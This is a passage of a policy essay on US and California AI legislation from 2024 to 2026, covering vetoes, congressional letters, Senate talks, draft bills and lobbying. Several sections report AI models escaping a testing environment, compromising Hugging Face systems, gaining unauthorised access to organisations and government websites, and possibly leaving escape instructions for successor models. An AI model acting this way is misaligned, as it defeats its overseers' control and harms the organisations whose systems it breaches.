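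Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, although smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it might give the public a "false sense of security" and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. These objections concerned the law's design. No developer had to show him that a particular model was safe, and the catastrophes in dispute hadn't happened.

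Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 probably don't fully explain his decision. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of developers, with no compulsory audits and no duty to hold back a dangerous model. This fits the view that lobbying mattered, since the companies had objected most to those burdens. But Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and the group's 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside verification and protection for whistleblowers. Li, who helped lead the group, had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI company, so sceptics could doubt her neutrality, but few people without industry ties know the technology as well.

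### Twenty-three questions

In 2026, two AI developers disclosed incidents that lawmakers could ask about. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

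House Democrats responded with three letters on 10 August. In one, 19 members asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with the two companies' chief executives and independent experts, MeriTalk reports. The other two letters went to the companies and contained 23 numbered questions, with answers due by 24 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

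The questions suggest that lay officials can find useful things to ask even when they can't check a safety case. Anyone can ask whether a model left instructions for its successor, and the answer matters a lot. In their letter to Anthropic, the members also complained that the company hadn't released the relevant logs. They wanted evidence that outsiders could examine, as well as the company's own account of what had happened.

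Members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so the decision belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had already met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in June. Altman told Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for new models, and Johnson called the meeting very good and productive. Johnson may have met critics as well, but a private meeting with a developer is more like consultancy than debate, because no opponent is there to challenge the developer's claims.

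### One week in September

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Safety warnings from Anthropic researchers drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from employees, including from lawmakers who rarely take a forceful part in debates about AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined in. Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI, and on a daytime television programme, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce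 Committee, talked about legislation on catastrophic risks.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in the same week. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. According to Scripps News, OpenAI's spokesman replied to both that the company had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report. The report may have answered some of Hawley's questions, but OpenAI chose what to put in it. Van Hollen's request addressed this problem better because it would have let specialists outside the company check its account.

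OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that their agents had accessed or misused several government websites, including one in Australia. Hearings took place in October at the New York City Council and in Australia. Hearings let officials question people from the industry in public, but they usually end without a ruling on whether a safety argument is sound.

### The Senate's duty of care

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, as of 10 September, senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

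According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the duty of care might let the commerce secretary ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would have been fairly close to presenting a safety case to a lay decision-maker, since commerce secretaries are political appointees who seldom have a technical background. The department employs AI specialists, so much would have depended on what they told the secretary and whether the secretary listened.

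The talks soon ran into trouble. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups, including ARI, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws (ARI, 2026). The groups cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as proof that Congress had to act.

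By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, and neither he nor his Democratic counterpart, Amy Klobuchar, expected committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators had also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

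The company leaders signed the White House accord on the day the stalled talks became public. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Politicians who argued for or against the Senate bill disagreed about state laws, self-policing and whether regulation would slow the industry down. None of the reasons they gave depended on the quality of a developer's safety case.

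### Who would have to prove what

In October 2026, Anthropic privately sent a few congressional offices a draft bill. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the harm was foreseeable and imminent and would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts adds in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no other federal agency could suspend a model, and that no incident disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale.

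Anthropic's draft would reverse the burden of proof in a safety case. Neither the developer with 40 failed attempts nor the government can show whether the developer's model can break into a company's network. If the developer had to prove safety, it couldn't release the model. Under the draft, the model would go on sale, because the government would have to convince a judge that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The judge would probably be a generalist, like the judges who missed the planted flaws in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment.

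Putting the burden of proof on the government protects developers from officials who reject everything they don't understand, and it stops a hostile administration from shutting down a company on a pretext. But the government would have to find evidence of danger even though the developer has most of the records. The evaluators would help if they had good access and could tell officials about risks that weren't yet imminent.

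Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The exchange shows how informed critics can help legislators, although it took place only because someone leaked the draft.

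### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, and voters in the same election passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Some of the 56% may therefore have been concerned about electricity prices and not about AI models escaping human control.

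*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the new majority's Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. A committee could use them to obtain test logs, internal warnings or drafts of a safety case, but it would then need someone who could understand them. The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents with help from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The industry contacts may know the most, but they may also work for the company whose system failed or for one of its rivals.

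Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting the bill to leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting and add audits for cases where AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, proposed a special committee on AI and made strong requirements for outside evaluation one of his priorities, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees made no sense.

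In early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the main ideas for a federal law, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The proposals, any of which Trump can veto, ranged from safety standards and continuous independent evaluation to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Did incidents and insiders matter more than written arguments?

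The timing suggests that lawmakers responded more to the July incidents and Coxon's resignation than to published criticism. METR and others had published detailed criticism of developers' safety arguments by the spring of 2026, but the letters and inquiries came after the incidents, and a wider group of lawmakers spoke up after Coxon resigned. House Democrats asked in their letters about logs, causes and negligence. Trahan's rewrite also covers incident reporting and Coxon's main worry, AI systems that build other AI systems.

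If lawmakers did respond this way, they may have been rational. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's controls are weak. She also thinks the chance of a serious escape within a year is 50% if the controls are weak and 5% if they are strong. After an escape, her estimate that the controls are weak should rise to about 71%. If the developer publishes a reassuring safety report instead, her estimate should fall only to about 19%, assuming that developers with strong controls would always publish one and those with weak controls would do so 95% of the time. An incident deserves more weight than a document nearly every developer would publish, because an incident is hard to fake and bad for the company that reports it.

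A resignation is weaker evidence. Coxon knew the companies from the inside and gave up his job, so he had less reason to exaggerate than a lobbyist does. But a company with thousands of employees will probably have a few who think it is reckless, whether or not it is. Hubinger's agreement adds some weight because he was criticising his current employer. A senator could not learn from either man's posts which tests were inadequate or what a law should require.

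Other explanations also fit these events, since much of the legislation predates the incidents. Legislators had been working on both California auditing bills since 2025, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed that year without any comparable scandal. Trahan and her co-author introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which was hardly enough time to write it. The Assembly voted for SB 813 before Coxon resigned. The incidents may have helped these bills advance, but someone had already argued for them in writing.

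The election is another possible cause. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so candidates had good reason to address the issue two months before a vote. Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's call for national rules, Newsom's signature and Hawley's inquiry also all came within about three days that month. A few days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. A lawmaker who changed her mind that September could have been responding to any of these.

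Earlier written arguments may also have helped legislators understand the events of 2026. A legislator who had never heard of models hiding their goals might have taken the Hugging Face attack for an ordinary security failure. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislators paid about as much attention to expert information as to stories, although none of the emails they received was as alarming as the events of 2026.

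The change was also mostly in what lawmakers said. By early December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive safety law for frontier models, and the only major laws of that September came from a state that had been working on them for more than a year. Researchers could learn more by comparing successive drafts of bills from before and after each incident to see which clauses changed and whose wording the new clauses resembled. Bertrand and colleagues used a similar method to study comments on federal rules.

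### Lobbying and campaign money

The AI industry has spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited money), had collected more than $100 million by late 2025 to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

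Groups that want to restrict AI have also received money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt frontier development with a budget between $1 million and $10 million. Like the poorly funded critic in the economists' models, groups that want a halt have far less to spend than companies that want to continue.

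Lobbyists also give lawmakers economic estimates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue, which the group's economist attributed to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Legislators can see without redoing the calculation that more than 90% of the savings depend on the contestable prediction that AI would be adopted faster.

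Spending on this scale has not always worked. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the trade group had asked him to veto. But these decisions were public, and influence is easier to exercise where nobody has to vote. For example, a lobbyist can persuade a committee chair not to schedule a bill and leave almost no trace.

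### When developers ask for rules

On 9 September, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these include common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and compulsory evaluations before a developer deploys a model. That month, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before frontier training continues. The decision would come much earlier than in METR's reviews of released models, and the safety case would be harder to judge because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

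On a generous reading, OpenAI had learned from its own agents' behaviour. It also had a practical reason to want a national rule for all developers, which would help with two problems. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and developers that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on competition grounds in September, after the companies' leaders had endorsed a slower pace.

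On a sceptical reading, OpenAI wanted to choose its own regulation. Stanciuc says that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Large companies can afford evaluations and compliance staff more easily than small competitors can. OpenAI favoured Senate talks on overriding state laws, and its president was helping to fund a campaign against such laws. As recently as June, Altman had opposed compulsory approval of new models. OpenAI also gave up little by supporting California's auditing bill, since it announced its support at about the same time as the governor's office announced that he had signed the bill.

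Both readings can be partly true, and they predict much the same public statements. OpenAI's response to a rule that would hurt it, such as one that requires an evaluator it didn't choose or lets a regulator block further training, would be better evidence of its motives. Legislators can use the proposal without settling that question. They can start with the promised safety case and add what an interested developer might leave out, such as who judges it and what happens if it fails.

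Anthropic has asked for regulation for longer than OpenAI has, but safety advocates thought its draft bill was too weak. In October, when it filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In its risk reports, it had argued that the risks from its current models were very low. The two statements are compatible, because investors need to know about future models as well as present ones, but Anthropic had very different incentives when making them. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a share offering, so its lawyers have reason to include everything. A developer that lists another risk in its safety case mostly makes its own position harder. SB 53's penalties for false statements change that incentive a little, and legislators could go further by penalising developers that omit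 test results they knew about.
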